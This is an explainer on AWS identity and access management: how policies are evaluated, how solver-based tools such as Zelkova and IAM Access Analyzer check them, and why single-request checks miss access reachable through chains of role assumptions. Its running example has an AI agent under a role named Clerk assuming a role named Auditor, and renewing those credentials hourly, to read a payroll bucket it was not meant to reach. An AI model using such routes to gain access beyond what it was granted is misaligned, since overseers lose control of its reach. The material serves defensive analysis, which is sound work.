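# Single-request policy checks and multi-step authority in cloud identity systems

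## How a cloud service decides a request and how one role leads to another

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud platform that accepts or refuses each request to use the platform's storage, computing or databases. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure control it by writing policies, which are short documents setting out who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. Someone reviewing those policies can check whether a given kind of request would succeed today, or what access a user or program could end up with after a series of permitted requests. The two answers can differ even in a very small system.

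Suppose a company keeps salary files in a storage bucket named payroll and runs an AI agent under a role named Clerk. A principal is any user, role or service in whose name a request is made, and a role is an identity with its own permissions that other principals may take on for a limited time. No policy lets Clerk read the bucket. If the agent requests a salary file, AWS refuses, and a tool that checks whether Clerk can read payroll reports that it cannot. But the same account has a role named Auditor that can read the bucket, and Clerk is on the list of principals who may take on Auditor. The agent can therefore request Auditor's credentials and use them to get the file, even though AWS applies every policy correctly and the tool's report is true.

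### Requests and the policies that govern them

In access control, a request is a tuple (principal, action, resource, context). The context is everything else that a policy may test. According to AWS's *Processing the request context*, it can include the network address, the time of day, whether the caller signed in with a second factor, and tags (key-value labels) on the principal or the resource.

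For example, a policy statement might allow a principal to create one named bucket if the principal has the tag "dept" with the value 123. The statement does not match a request to delete the bucket, or a request from a principal whose "dept" tag is 321 or missing. AWS refuses such requests unless another policy allows them, because refusal is the default for everyone except the account's root user (the identity that comes with the account and has full access to it).

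Several kinds of policy can apply to a single request. In the table below, an account is the container in which a customer keeps its users, roles and resources, and an organisation is a group of accounts managed together.

| Policy type | Where it sits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | A user, group or role | Grants that identity actions on resources |
| Resource-based policy | A resource, such as a bucket | Grants the listed principals use of that resource |
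| Trust policy | A role | A resource-based policy listing who may take on the role |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Caps what the identity's own policies can grant |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Caps what that session can do |
| Service control policy (SCP) | An organisation, or some of its accounts | Caps the principals in those accounts |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | An organisation, or some of its accounts | Caps access to the resources in those accounts, by outsiders too |

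The four kinds of cap never grant permissions, and they have gaps. SCPs do not bind service-linked roles, which belong to AWS's own services, or principals in the organisation's management account, so no SCP restricts an agent that runs in that account.

### The order of evaluation

The description of its enforcement logic that AWS (2025) published gives this sequence for a request within one account:

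1. AWS searches every applicable policy for a Deny statement that matches. One match ends the matter, whatever the other policies allow.
2. If RCPs apply, they must contain a matching Allow. AWS attaches a standard RCP that allows everything and that customers cannot remove, so RCPs in practice restrict access only through Deny statements.
3. If SCPs apply, they must also contain a matching Allow.
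4. AWS looks at the policy on the resource. For some principals an Allow here settles the request at once.
5. Otherwise the principal's identity-based policies must contain an Allow.
6. The permissions boundary, if there is one, must allow the request.
7. The session policy, if the session has one, must allow it as well.

Most of these stages form a plain conjunction, so their order does not affect the result. The exception is the fourth stage, where an Allow can make later refusals irrelevant. How far it does so depends on how the resource policy identifies the principal. If the policy lists a role, the role's permissions boundary and any session policy still apply. If it lists one particular session of that role, neither applies, although an explicit Deny in either still does. The same is true if the policy lists everybody and uses a condition to narrow the grant to the role's identifier,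 even though this looks nearly equivalent to listing the role.

For a request that a role session makes to an ordinary resource in its own account, such as a bucket, these rules come down to one formula:

allowed = ¬D ∧ RCP ∧ SCP ∧ [ R₁ ∨ ( (R₂ ∨ I) ∧ B ∧ S ) ]

D is true if any applicable policy contains a matching Deny. RCP, SCP, B and S are true if the resource control policies, service control policies, permissions boundary and session policy, respectively, allow the request or do not exist. I is true if the role's identity-based policies contain an Allow. R₂ is true if the resource policy contains an Allow that lists the role, and R₁ is true if it contains one that lists the session directly or reaches it through the condition just described. The role's effective permissions are the set of requests that make the formula true in one state. A state consists of all the policies, roles and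 resources that exist at one moment, and the credentials that the principal under study holds at that moment.

Published summaries of the logic are often less detailed. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) lists six stages, without RCPs, and describes any same-account Allow in a resource policy as final. That would overstate what a role with a permissions boundary can do. For someone looking for dangerous access, overstating it is less harmful than understating it, because the result is false alarms rather than missed access.

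AWS applies a stricter rule to requests that cross accounts. It evaluates the request in both the principal's account and the resource's account, and both evaluations must return Allow. In an example from AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, a developer named Carlos wants to save a file in a bucket that belongs to a different account from his role, Demo. Demo's policy allows every action on objects in the company's production bucket and denies every action on any bucket with "log" in its name. Carlos first tries the bucket for production logs by mistake, and the Deny in his own account blocks the request. He then tries the production bucket, and the request succeeds because his account allows it and the bucket's policy allows Demo to write.

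Carlos cannot delete the file afterwards, though. Demo's policy allows deletion, but the bucket's policy allows only reading, writing, replicating and restoring. If the role and the bucket were in the same account, either policy would be enough and the deletion would succeed. So moving a resource into a role's account can widen the role's access without any change to a policy.

A resource owner may also list a whole foreign account and let that account's administrator choose who gets in. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, call this delegation, and note that a principal can pass on only the access it has itself. They describe the authorization engine as a procedure that takes a set of policies and one request and returns a decision. It runs about a billion times a second, and no decision takes into account what the principal might request next.

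### Taking on a role

AWS roles don't have the passwords or permanent access keys that users can have. Instead, whoever takes on a role receives temporary credentials for a session under it, as AWS's *IAM roles* explains. The request to take on a role has an action (sts:AssumeRole) and a resource (the role), and AWS evaluates it against policies like any other request. A role is the only kind of object in AWS that is both a principal and a resource, which makes chains of roles possible.

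Within one account, an administrator can permit the request in two ways. If the role's trust policy lists the calling principal directly, the caller needs no policy of its own. If the trust policy lists the account as a whole, the caller's identity-based policy must also allow it to assume the role. An Allow in the caller's policy is never enough by itself. AWS's *Announcing an update to IAM role trust policy behavior* describes a direct grant in the trust policy as both necessary and sufficient for one role to assume another in the same account. The usual limits still apply, so a permissions boundary on the caller that leaves out sts:AssumeRole would block the request. Across accounts, the trust policy must admit the other account or a principal in it, and an administrator in the caller's account must also allow the caller to make the request.

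If Auditor's trust policy lists Clerk directly, the route to the payroll bucket exists even if Clerk's own policies are empty. A reviewer who reads only the policies attached to Clerk will not find it.

A successful call returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. The caller uses them to sign later requests, which then carry the new role as their principal. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a session lasts an hour by default. It can last from fifteen minutes up to the limit the administrator has set for the role, which is between one and twelve hours. When a role session assumes another role, which AWS calls role chaining, the new session lasts at most an hour. The new permissions replace the old ones for any request signed with the new credentials. AWS does not cancel the earlier credentials, so a program can keep both sets and choose between them for each request.

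Expiry is a weaker limit than you would expect from these numbers. A program on an AWS virtual machine receives fresh credentials for its assigned role before the old ones expire, so an agent running as Clerk could call AssumeRole every hour and hold Auditor's permissions almost continuously. Shevrin and Margalit assume that credentials last as long as the attack does, which seems the right simplification for establishing an upper limit.

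The caller can also influence the new session. It can pass a session policy, which can only narrow what the role allows. This is a convenient way to give an agent a small part of a broad role, provided that whoever launches the agent makes the call and the agent cannot repeat it without the restriction. A caller with the necessary permission can also attach session tags, which override role tags with the same key. For example, if a role has the earlier statement that lets principals with the tag dept=123 create a bucket, a caller who can assume the role and choose the tags freely can supply the value 123 itself. Tags marked as transitive carry over to later sessions in the chain. Earlier requests therefore partly determine the context of a later one, and a check that treats the current tags as fixed can miss access that is one step away.

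Trust policies can also impose conditions, such as a second sign-in factor, a particular tag on the caller or, for outside companies, an agreed identifier. Until 2022, these conditions did not apply in one case. A role whose own policy allowed it to assume itself could do so, and so extend its temporary credentials, even if its trust policy did not list it. AWS closed this loophole, first for roles that had not recently used it. By AWS's count, the loophole involved about 0.0001% of all roles, but a model of AWS built on the old rule would now be wrong about them.

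In Google Cloud and Azure, unlike in AWS, a "role" is a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal. Google Cloud's closest equivalent to an AWS role is a service account, which another principal with the right permission can impersonate to obtain short-lived tokens. Azure's is a managed identity, which an administrator assigns to resources so that programs running on them can obtain its tokens.

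### Permission and authority

Computer security had terms for the gap between Clerk's refused request and the agent's eventual success long before cloud platforms existed. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguished two ways a user can get information they initially had no right to read. In a de jure transfer, the user acquires the right to read the information. In a de facto transfer, the user gets the information itself, usually as a copy and with someone's help, and may never acquire the right.

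Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, adapted this into a distinction between permission and authority, which Miller (2011) later developed at length in *Robust Composition*. Permission covers the actions that a program may perform on the objects it can access directly. Authority covers the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. Their example has two programs, called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to a system's password file. Bob does not, but it may send messages to Alice, which writes whatever Bob requests. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having permission to do so.

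The meanings of "permission" and "authority" are still disputed. In an August 2026 discussion that began with *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), David Nicol proposed that permission is what an organisation's rules say people may do, and authority is what the system lets them do. The computer scientist Alan Karp objected that neither is social. He defined permission as the ability to invoke something, and authority as what results from invoking it. Karp gave the example of a web page whose file only the server and the administrator may read. Any visitor can still see the contents, because the server reads the file and sends them out. Karp added that authority changes whenever the invoked program's behaviour changes, even if every permission stays the same. In a cloud account, that would mean that a software update can expand what an agent can bring about without any change to the policies.

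The contents of the payroll bucket can leak in both of the ways Bishop and Snyder describe. When the agent assumes Auditor, it gets credentials that include the right to read the bucket, which is close to a de jure transfer. If Auditor's trust policy no longer lists Clerk, but Clerk may call a small reporting program that runs under Auditor and returns salary figures on request, the agent can still get the figures without ever holding Auditor's credentials. A search that tracks only credential transfers and policy changes would miss this second path.

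Miller set out which calculations can rule such an outcome out. The set of current permissions is trivial to compute, but it is unsafe as a basis for saying that Bob will never affect an object, because it leaves out indirect access. Miller attaches the same warning to every estimate of future permissions, even a generous one. Bob's true eventual authority would answer the question, but it depends on how programs will behave and cannot in general be computed. What remains is to compute something larger:

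eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

The topology-based bound depends only on who may access what, on the assumption that every program will do anything its permissions allow. In the payroll case, it counts the reporting program as a full substitute for Auditor. The behaviour-based bound also uses what some trusted programs are known to do, for instance that the reporting program returns only departmental averages. Anything missing from either bound is also missing from the true set, but a bound may include things that the true set does not. The topology-based bound is cruder, so it rejects many arrangements that are in fact harmless. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) has since defined these informal notions in a small formal programming language.

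In what follows, transitive authority means everything that a principal can eventually bring about through a series of permitted requests.

### The two questions as formulas

Write q for a request, s for a state, and allowed(s, q) for the decision that the authorization engine would return in that state. Let Held(s) be the set of principals whose credentials the principal under study holds in s, and let bad(q) pick out the requests that the reviewer wants to rule out. A single-request check then asks whether this is true:

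Now(s) = ∃q : principal(q) ∈ Held(s) ∧ allowed(s, q) ∧ bad(q)

This condition holds if the policies allow some bad request that the principal can make in state s. The same check covers public access if Held(s) instead includes every outside principal. A "no" means that no combination of resource name, network address and tag produces such a request. There are too many combinations to try one at a time, so these checks use a solver for logical formulas.

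Reachability analysis needs one more ingredient, a relation step(s, q, s′), which holds if request q, once allowed, can turn state s into state s′. Reading a file leaves the state as it was. Assuming a role adds a principal to Held, and some requests rewrite the policies themselves. It has to be a relation because a single request can have several outcomes. A caller who may replace a role's policy, for example, also chooses the new text, and the tuple of principal, action, resource and context does not contain that text. The question becomes:

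Later(s₀) = ∃n ≥ 0, q₁ … qₙ, s₁ … sₙ : for every i from 1 to n, principal(qᵢ) ∈ Held(sᵢ₋₁) ∧ allowed(sᵢ₋₁, qᵢ) ∧ step(sᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, sᵢ); and Now(sₙ)

For the company with the payroll bucket, Held(s₀) contains only Clerk, and Now(s₀) is false. The request (Clerk, sts:AssumeRole, Auditor, c) is allowed and leads to a state s₁ in which Held contains Clerk and Auditor. In s₁, the request (Auditor, s3:GetObject, a salary file, c′) is allowed, so Now(s₁) is true, and Later(s₀) is true with n = 1. When n = 0, the formula for Later reduces to the formula for Now. Any access that a single-request check finds is therefore reachable, but access that the check doesn't find may still be reachable through a series of requests.

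The reviewer has to define a bad request by its action and resource, and use Held to track whose requests count. The request that finally reads the salary file is made as Auditor, and Auditor is supposed to read salary files. If the reviewer defines a bad request as one in which Clerk reads the bucket, Later(s₀) is false and the analysis misses the path. The reviewer also has to decide how to count the reporting program. The cautious, topology-based approach treats permission to call the program as a step that adds Auditor to Held, as if the agent had received the credentials.

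This formula assumes that only the principal under study acts. If an administrator edits a policy in the meantime, the edit creates a new starting state, and the old answer may not hold for it.

Whether an algorithm can always answer the longer question depends on the rules for changing permissions. A well-known 1970s paper by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that it is easy to design rules for which no such algorithm exists. Miller notes that readers often take the paper to rule out an algorithm altogether, but researchers have proved the question decidable for at least three protection systems. Shevrin and Margalit avoid the difficulty by building a finite model of an AWS organisation, with separate components for the organisation's state, the attacker's credentials and permissions, the evaluation logic and the effects of each action. A model checker, a program that explores every state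 the model can reach, then either lists the steps to the target or proves that the model contains no such series.

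## Checking what one policy allows with a solver

The simplest single-request check covers one policy. The IAM Policy Simulator tests individual requests, as AWS points out, so it cannot check every request that even one policy might allow, because an IPv6 address alone can take 2¹²⁸ values. AWS therefore built Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver looks for values that make a formula over strings, numbers and bits true, or proves that none exist.

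### From policy text to a formula

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described the translation in 2018. The unknowns are the parts of a request: the principal p, the action a, the resource r, and one variable for each context key, such as the caller's network address. A statement S matches a request under this condition:

match(S) = (p is one of S's principals) ∧ (a is one of S's actions) ∧ (r is one of S's resources) ∧ (all of S's conditions hold)

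The policy allows the request if at least one of its Allow statements A₁ … Aₘ matches and none of its Deny statements D₁ … Dₙ does:

allows = (match(A₁) ∨ … ∨ match(Aₘ)) ∧ ¬(match(D₁) ∨ … ∨ match(Dₙ))

Most of the difficulty is in match(S), because policies contain wildcards, address ranges and conditions on keys that a request may lack. In the table, a VPC (virtual private cloud) is a customer's private network inside AWS.

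| In the policy | In the formula |
|---|---|
| Resource `cs2*/Exam*` | r begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
| Resource `ab*bc` | r begins with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |
| Resource `cs???/Exam*` | r matches the regular expression `cs.../Exam.*` |
| Source address in 11.22.33.0/24 | The request has an address, and its first 24 bits are those of 11.22.33.0 |
| `StringEquals`, source VPC, V | The request has a source VPC, and it is V |
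| `StringEqualsIfExists`, source VPC, V | If the request has a source VPC, it is V |

The wildcard `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Simple tests of a string's beginning, end and contents are enough for patterns with up to two asterisks, provided that the matched pieces cannot overlap. The string "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it is too short to match `ab*bc`, so Zelkova explicitly excludes it. With three asterisks, the simple tests also fail to check the order of the pieces, so they would accept "acbd" for `a*b*c*d`. For those patterns Zelkova uses regular expressions, which are slower to solve.

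The formula represents each IP address as a string of 32 bits. To test whether an address is in the range 11.22.33.0/24, it blanks out the last 8 bits and compares the other 24 with those of 11.22.33.0. The solver can then derive that every address in this range is also in the wider range 11.22.0.0/16.

Each context key gets two variables, one for its value and one for whether the request includes the key. The second is needed because a `StringEquals` condition fails when the key is missing but `StringEqualsIfExists` succeeds, which can determine whether a resource is public.

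### A bucket of exam papers

Backes and colleagues illustrate the method with a university course that keeps its exam and the answers in a bucket named cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the bucket, but denies students the answers. Every statement concerns the action getObject, which reads a file. With that part left out, the formulas are:

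X = (p = students ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y = (r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = answers)

Y allows everything that X allows if X ⟹ Y holds for every possible request. The solver tests this by searching for a counterexample, a request that makes X ∧ ¬Y true. X only allows requests for files in cs240, so Y's Allow statement would match any counterexample, and only Y's Deny could refuse it. That Deny only applies when a student requests the answers, but X's first statement only allows requests for the exam, and its second only allows requests from teaching assistants. No request can meet these conditions, so the solver finds that X ∧ ¬Y is unsatisfiable, and the implication holds.

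The reverse implication, Y ⟹ X, is false. A teaching assistant or a stranger may read a class roster under Y but not under X. Y also allows the stranger to read the answers, because its Deny statement lists only students. Y therefore makes the answers public, although its author presumably meant to keep them from everyone outside the teaching staff.

### Writing the rule as another policy

Zelkova needs no separate language for security rules, because a rule can be written as a policy that allows the most anyone should be able to do. Suppose the university wants files to be readable only from its own VPC. Its administrator writes a bounding policy B with two Allow statements. One allows getObject from that VPC, and the other allows every other action from anywhere. The second statement makes the comparison ignore uploads and other actions that the rule doesn't cover. It gives no one access,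 because B is never attached to a bucket.

A policy P satisfies the rule if P ⟹ B, that is, if P ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable. ¬B describes exactly the getObject requests from outside the VPC, so it corresponds to bad(q) in the formula for a single-request check. Policy Y violates the rule because it has no condition on the network.

In *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, Gacek (2020) checks a policy that allows one account to read a bucket but denies every request whose source VPC is not vpc-abc. To find out whether anyone can use the bucket from outside vpc-abc, Gacek compares the policy with a bound that allows all actions on the bucket from vpc-abc and nothing else. Zelkova returns "LESS_PERMISSIVE", so nobody can. The Deny also covers requests from the open internet, which have no source VPC, because AWS's negated operators, such as `StringNotEquals`, succeed when the key is missing.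 Someone who assumed that a missing key makes every condition fail would wrongly conclude that the account's users could read the bucket from the open internet.

Checking the implication in both directions shows whether the first policy is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other refuses. A bound can also set the minimum that a policy must allow. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, uses Zelkova this way to check that a new customer's policy grants the permissions the service needs.

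### What "public" means

Few customers will write a bounding policy, so AWS supplies the rule for the most common worry. The Block Public Access setting in S3, AWS's storage service, rejects bucket policies that would open a bucket to the public. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) calls the property this setting checks "trust safety", which means that the policy allows access only to trusted principals. The tool has to work out which principals are trusted using only the policy.

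According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, the check for public access starts by assuming that a bucket policy is public. It treats the policy as non-public only if the policy limits access to fixed values of certain keys, including the principal, account, source VPC and source address. A fixed value contains no wildcard and no placeholder that AWS fills in when the request arrives.

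Whether a policy is public therefore depends little on how many people it admits. In an example from AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*, a policy that admits everyone in one named organisation, possibly hundreds of thousands of users, is not public. Another policy admits only a user named Alice who has the tag "finance", belongs to some organisation, has signed in with a second factor, uses an encrypted connection and calls from the private address 10.20.30.40. That policy is public because none of its restrictions refers to anything the bucket's owner controls. A stranger can create a user named Alice in their own account, add the tag, set up an organisation, turn on the second factor, use an encrypted connection and give a machine in their own private network the address 10.20.30.40.

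### Counting addresses

Network addresses don't fit this scheme neatly. A large company may own a /8 block, which holds 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses, and a policy that admits only that block shouldn't count as public. But 256 such blocks make up the IPv4 address space, so a policy that lists all of them admits every IPv4 address. AWS therefore needed a threshold, and after talking to customers it chose to call a policy public if it admits more than 2²⁴ addresses.

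A solver is poorly suited to counting the IP addresses a policy allows, because it searches for one request that satisfies a formula. Adding up the ranges in the policy's text doesn't work either, since ranges can overlap and Deny statements can remove parts of them. In *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems by dividing the addresses into classes that the policy treats alike and testing one address from each class.

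In their example, a policy admits users named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7 (every address that begins with 14 or 15) and users named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7 (those that begin with 20 or 21). It also denies every request from 14.0.0.0/8. A further statement admits one fixed account, and the checker removes it beforehand because a fixed account is trusted wherever it calls from. Three classes remain, and the solver receives one formula:

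(2²⁴ if the policy allows some request from 14.0.0.0, else 0) + (2²⁴ if it allows some request from 15.0.0.0, else 0) + (2²⁵ if it allows some request from 20.0.0.0, else 0) > 2²⁴

The Deny statement makes the first term zero. The other two add up to 50,331,648, so the policy is public.

Some solvers handle strings well but cannot do arithmetic. For these, D'Antoni and colleagues work out beforehand which combinations of classes would exceed the limit. In the example, a policy exceeds it by admitting both 14.0.0.0/8 and 15.0.0.0/8, or by admitting 20.0.0.0/7. The formula then needs only "and" and "or". They tried both versions on 700,000 policies that contain addresses, with a time limit of three seconds each. The version with arithmetic timed out on 13 policies, and the version without it timed out on 7.

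### Listing who has access

A yes-or-no answer helps only someone who already knows what to ask. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, instead uses Zelkova to produce a list of findings, each a short description of who has access, and a person then decides which of them are intended. Gacek requires the list to be sound, precise and short. A list is sound if every access the policy allows is covered by some finding. It must also be precise because "Everybody has access" is a sound finding for any policy but is useless unless it is true.

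The method, stratified abstraction, starts with the broadest description and narrows it only where necessary. For example, a policy might allow requests from network A or network B, also allow requests from organisation 2, and deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. A request can come from A, B or some other network, and from organisation 1, organisation 2 or some other one, which makes nine combinations. The policy allows five of them. Instead of listing all five, Access Analyzer uses Zelkova to check, for each description, whether the policy allows a request that fits that description but none of the narrower ones below it.

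1. For "anyone" the answer is no, since every allowed request comes from one of the networks or organisations that the policy mentions. Access Analyzer therefore moves on to the four descriptions that fix one network or one organisation.
2. For "from network A" it is yes, because the policy admits callers from A who belong to some other organisation. This becomes a finding, and nothing narrower within it needs checking.
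3. For "from organisation 2" it is yes as well, which gives a second finding.
4. For "from network B" and "from organisation 1" it is no. Narrower descriptions cover everything that the policy allows there.
5. For "from network B and organisation 1" it is yes, which gives the third and last finding.

Six queries have produced three findings. The second is slightly too broad, because the policy refuses members of organisation 2 who call from network B. An exact finding would need an "except", and AWS preferred findings that people can read quickly. The error is safe because a reviewer who accepts all three findings has accepted everything the policy allows.

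When Access Analyzer cannot decide whether access is possible, it too reports access that may not exist, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. It leaves out access by AWS's own services, so the list is complete only for other principals. Since June 2025, Access Analyzer has also combined several kinds of policy to list the users and roles inside an organisation that can reach selected resources (AWS, 2025).

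### Speed, and the tools customers can use

Wildcards make checking what a policy allows PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm can need exponentially more time as policies grow. Real policies are much easier to check. In 2018, Backes and colleagues drew one million policy questions at random from Zelkova's workload, and the tool answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. By 2022 the workload had grown to about a billion solver queries a day.

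Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer, because a solver can stall on a problem that looks trivial. Two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, since the first pattern is a narrower form of the second. Backes and colleagues wrote an extension of Z3 for such cases. If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot translate, Zelkova returns "unknown". Whoever uses the result has to treat "unknown" as a possible yes, as Block Public Access does when it treats a policy that times out as public.

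Customers have been able to run some of these comparisons themselves since November 2023, when AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced the first custom policy checks. AWS (2024) later added checks for public access and for access to critical resources. A company can build these checks into its release process so that a policy that fails one never takes effect. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three operations.

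| Operation | What it decides |
|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | Whether a new version of a policy allows anything that the existing version does not |
| CheckAccessNotGranted | Whether a policy allows any of the access that the customer has specified |
| CheckNoPublicAccess | Whether a resource policy could grant public access to a given type of resource |

CheckNoNewAccess performs the comparison P ⟹ B, with the new policy as P and the existing one as B. In one of AWS's examples, the new version fails the check because it drops a condition, even though it grants the same actions as the old one. The "existing" policy need not be in use anywhere. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* page links to reference policies that customers can submit in its place, which turns the operation into a check against a fixed rule. CheckNoPublicAccess also accepts role trust policies, as AWS notes, so it can detect a role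 that outsiders could assume.

AWS has gone further with Cedar, a separate open-source language that developers use to write access rules for their own applications. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a compiler that turns Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Its developers wrote the compiler in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and used Lean to prove that the translation is correct. If the analysis finds that a property holds, it holds for every possible request, and if it reports a violation, at least one real request violates the property. Backes and colleagues offer no comparable proof for Zelkova, so confidence in its results depends partly on how carefully AWS's engineers modeled the policy language.

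The same announcement includes an example of a change that looks harmless. A photo-sharing service lets people view a photo if they own it, or if it is an image file and not private. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones. Owners may view, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. With O for "the viewer is the owner", F for "it is an image file" and V for "it is private", the old rule is O ∨ (F ∧ ¬V) and the new one is (O ∨ F) ∧ ¬V. They differ when O and V are both true, so owners can no longer see their private photos. The tool reports the new policies as less permissive.

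### Whether anyone needs a solver for this

Kaushik (2022), an undergraduate researcher at UCLA who had built a simplified version of Zelkova, told the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec in *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik also argued that a proof is only as strong as the specification behind it, and that comparing two policies is an awkward way to express broad rules.

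AWS's own papers partly support the first claim. Bouchet and colleagues found that Block Public Access can usually clear a policy from its text alone. It removes the statements that admit only trusted principals and uses the solver only if any statements remain. In the address study, the same step removed about two thirds of the 700,000 policies before any counting began. A solver may be unnecessary when the possible values form a finite list. In *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, Parisel (2025) used Microsoft's catalogue of 15,481 Azure actions to expand each wildcard into the actions it covers, then subtracted those the role excludes, which produced an exact list without theorem-proving.

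AWS's resource names, addresses and tags don't form a list like that, however, and simple pattern matching gets some short policies wrong. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue. Both let any principal send messages, on condition that the message comes from a source named mytopic. The first uses the operator `ArnEquals` and is safe. The second uses `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, which requires every source listed in the request to be mytopic. If the request lists no source at all, there is nothing to fail the test:

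(the request has a source) ⟹ (the source is mytopic)

Anyone can therefore send messages to the second queue by leaving the source out. A script that looks for "any principal, no conditions" passes both policies, so it misses the open queue. A stricter script that flags every "any principal" catches the open queue but also flags the safe one. It would also flag a bucket policy that isn't public, such as one that allows everyone in one statement and denies everyone outside a single organisation in the next.

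The script's author can add rules for `ForAllValues`, for conditions on Alice that anyone can meet, and for Deny statements that cut into broad Allows. With enough rules, the script becomes a second implementation of the policy language, and its author can't know what it still leaves out. That seems acceptable for a company that wants to catch common mistakes in a few short policies, but it isn't acceptable for someone who wants to put an upper limit on what a program can do, because a single missed request makes the limit wrong. Bouchet and colleagues' shortcut is safe for this purpose because it clears only the policies it can verify and leaves the rest to the solver.

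Kaushik's point about specifications has held up better. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi, a company that stores its customers' data on AWS, built its own version of Zelkova's encoding to prove that its staff cannot access that data. Stedi looked for roles with permission to read and write any stored object. The obvious query, whether a role allows all of these actions, would have missed one role that could read every object but write none. The company caught that role only because it also checked whether each role was barred from all of these actions, and this one was not. Stedi's version also ignores conditions. This is cautious in an Allow statement, but in a Deny statement it makes a policy look stricter than it is, so the analysis could miss access.

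### What a "no" answer proves

Suppose Zelkova finds that P ∧ bad is unsatisfiable for a policy P. Unlike any amount of testing, this result establishes that P allows no bad request, not even one that lacks some of the keys, provided the translation is faithful.

The proof covers P alone, so a reviewer has to check the other applicable policies separately. It also assumes AWS's current list of actions. A policy can grant the public an action that S3 doesn't support yet, and Block Public Access treats such a policy as public in case AWS adds the action later.

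The solver proves only that P, as currently worded, allows no request of the kind the reviewer described. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of request, even those that would change P. AWS warns in its guide to Block Public Access that a user who is allowed to edit a bucket's policy could add a statement that lets them turn off the bucket's protection, so it recommends applying the setting to the whole account. A check for public reading can correctly return "no" the day before such a user changes the policy. Jeon and colleagues saw a similar gap between roles, since an employee might assume one role after another and end up in a customer's account. They avoided tracing such chains by checking every role inside the customer's account, where any chain would have to end. In the company with the AI agent, the "no" about Clerk and the payroll bucket is correct, but it doesn't cover the agent's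 request to assume Auditor, which is a different kind of request.

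## Checking all the policies that apply to one request

Several policies usually apply to a request in AWS, so a reviewer with a separate Zelkova result for each policy still has to work out what the policies allow together. Joining the results with "and" and "or" can give the wrong answer, even with two policies and one request.

### Why separate results cannot be joined

Barnett and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a request to read an object. The request comes from a role named Ace in account 111, and the object is in a bucket named Photo in account 222. The relevant policies are the identity-based policy on Ace and the resource policy on the bucket. Barnett and colleagues consider three cases.

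- **Case A:** The bucket's policy lets account 111 read objects, but Ace has no policy. AWS refuses the request, because nobody in account 111 has passed the access on to Ace.
- **Case B:** Ace's policy allows it to read from Photo, but the bucket has no policy. AWS refuses again. Otherwise any customer could get into Photo by writing a policy in their own account.
- **Case C:** Ace has the policy from case B and the bucket has the policy from case A. AWS allows the request. The bucket's policy doesn't mention Ace, but it leaves the choice to account 111's administrator, who has chosen Ace.

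If Zelkova checks each policy separately for a request by Ace, it gives these results:

| Case | Ace's policy allows it | Bucket's policy allows it | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Refuse |
| B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | Yes | No | Allow |

The bucket's policy gets a "no" in case C because it lists the principal 111, but the request comes from 111/Ace. Cases B and C therefore have the same pair of results but opposite decisions, so no rule that uses only these two results can be right in both. Joining them with "and" would miss Ace's access in case C, while "or" would miss no access in this example but would wrongly report it in case B and for every other role whose owner has written a similar policy.

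A different problem arises when the role and the bucket are in the same account and the bucket's policy allows the role to read. AWS allows the request if the role's own policy has no matching statement, but refuses it if that policy has a matching Deny. Zelkova returns "not allowed" for the role's policy either way. A reviewer could fix this by recording whether each refusal comes from a Deny or only from the lack of an Allow. That wouldn't distinguish case B from case C, though, because the bucket's policy has no Deny in either.

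Separate checks also fail when the reviewer asks about a kind of request instead of one particular request. Suppose Ace's policy covers only the files in Photo/cats, and the bucket's policy admits account 111 only to Photo/dogs. Each policy allows some request to read from Photo, so two separate searches would both succeed, but no file satisfies both policies. In symbols, with I(q) and R(q) for "this policy allows request q":

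(∃q : I(q)) ∧ (∃q : R(q)) does not imply ∃q : I(q) ∧ R(q)

The solver therefore needs both policies in one formula that describes one request.

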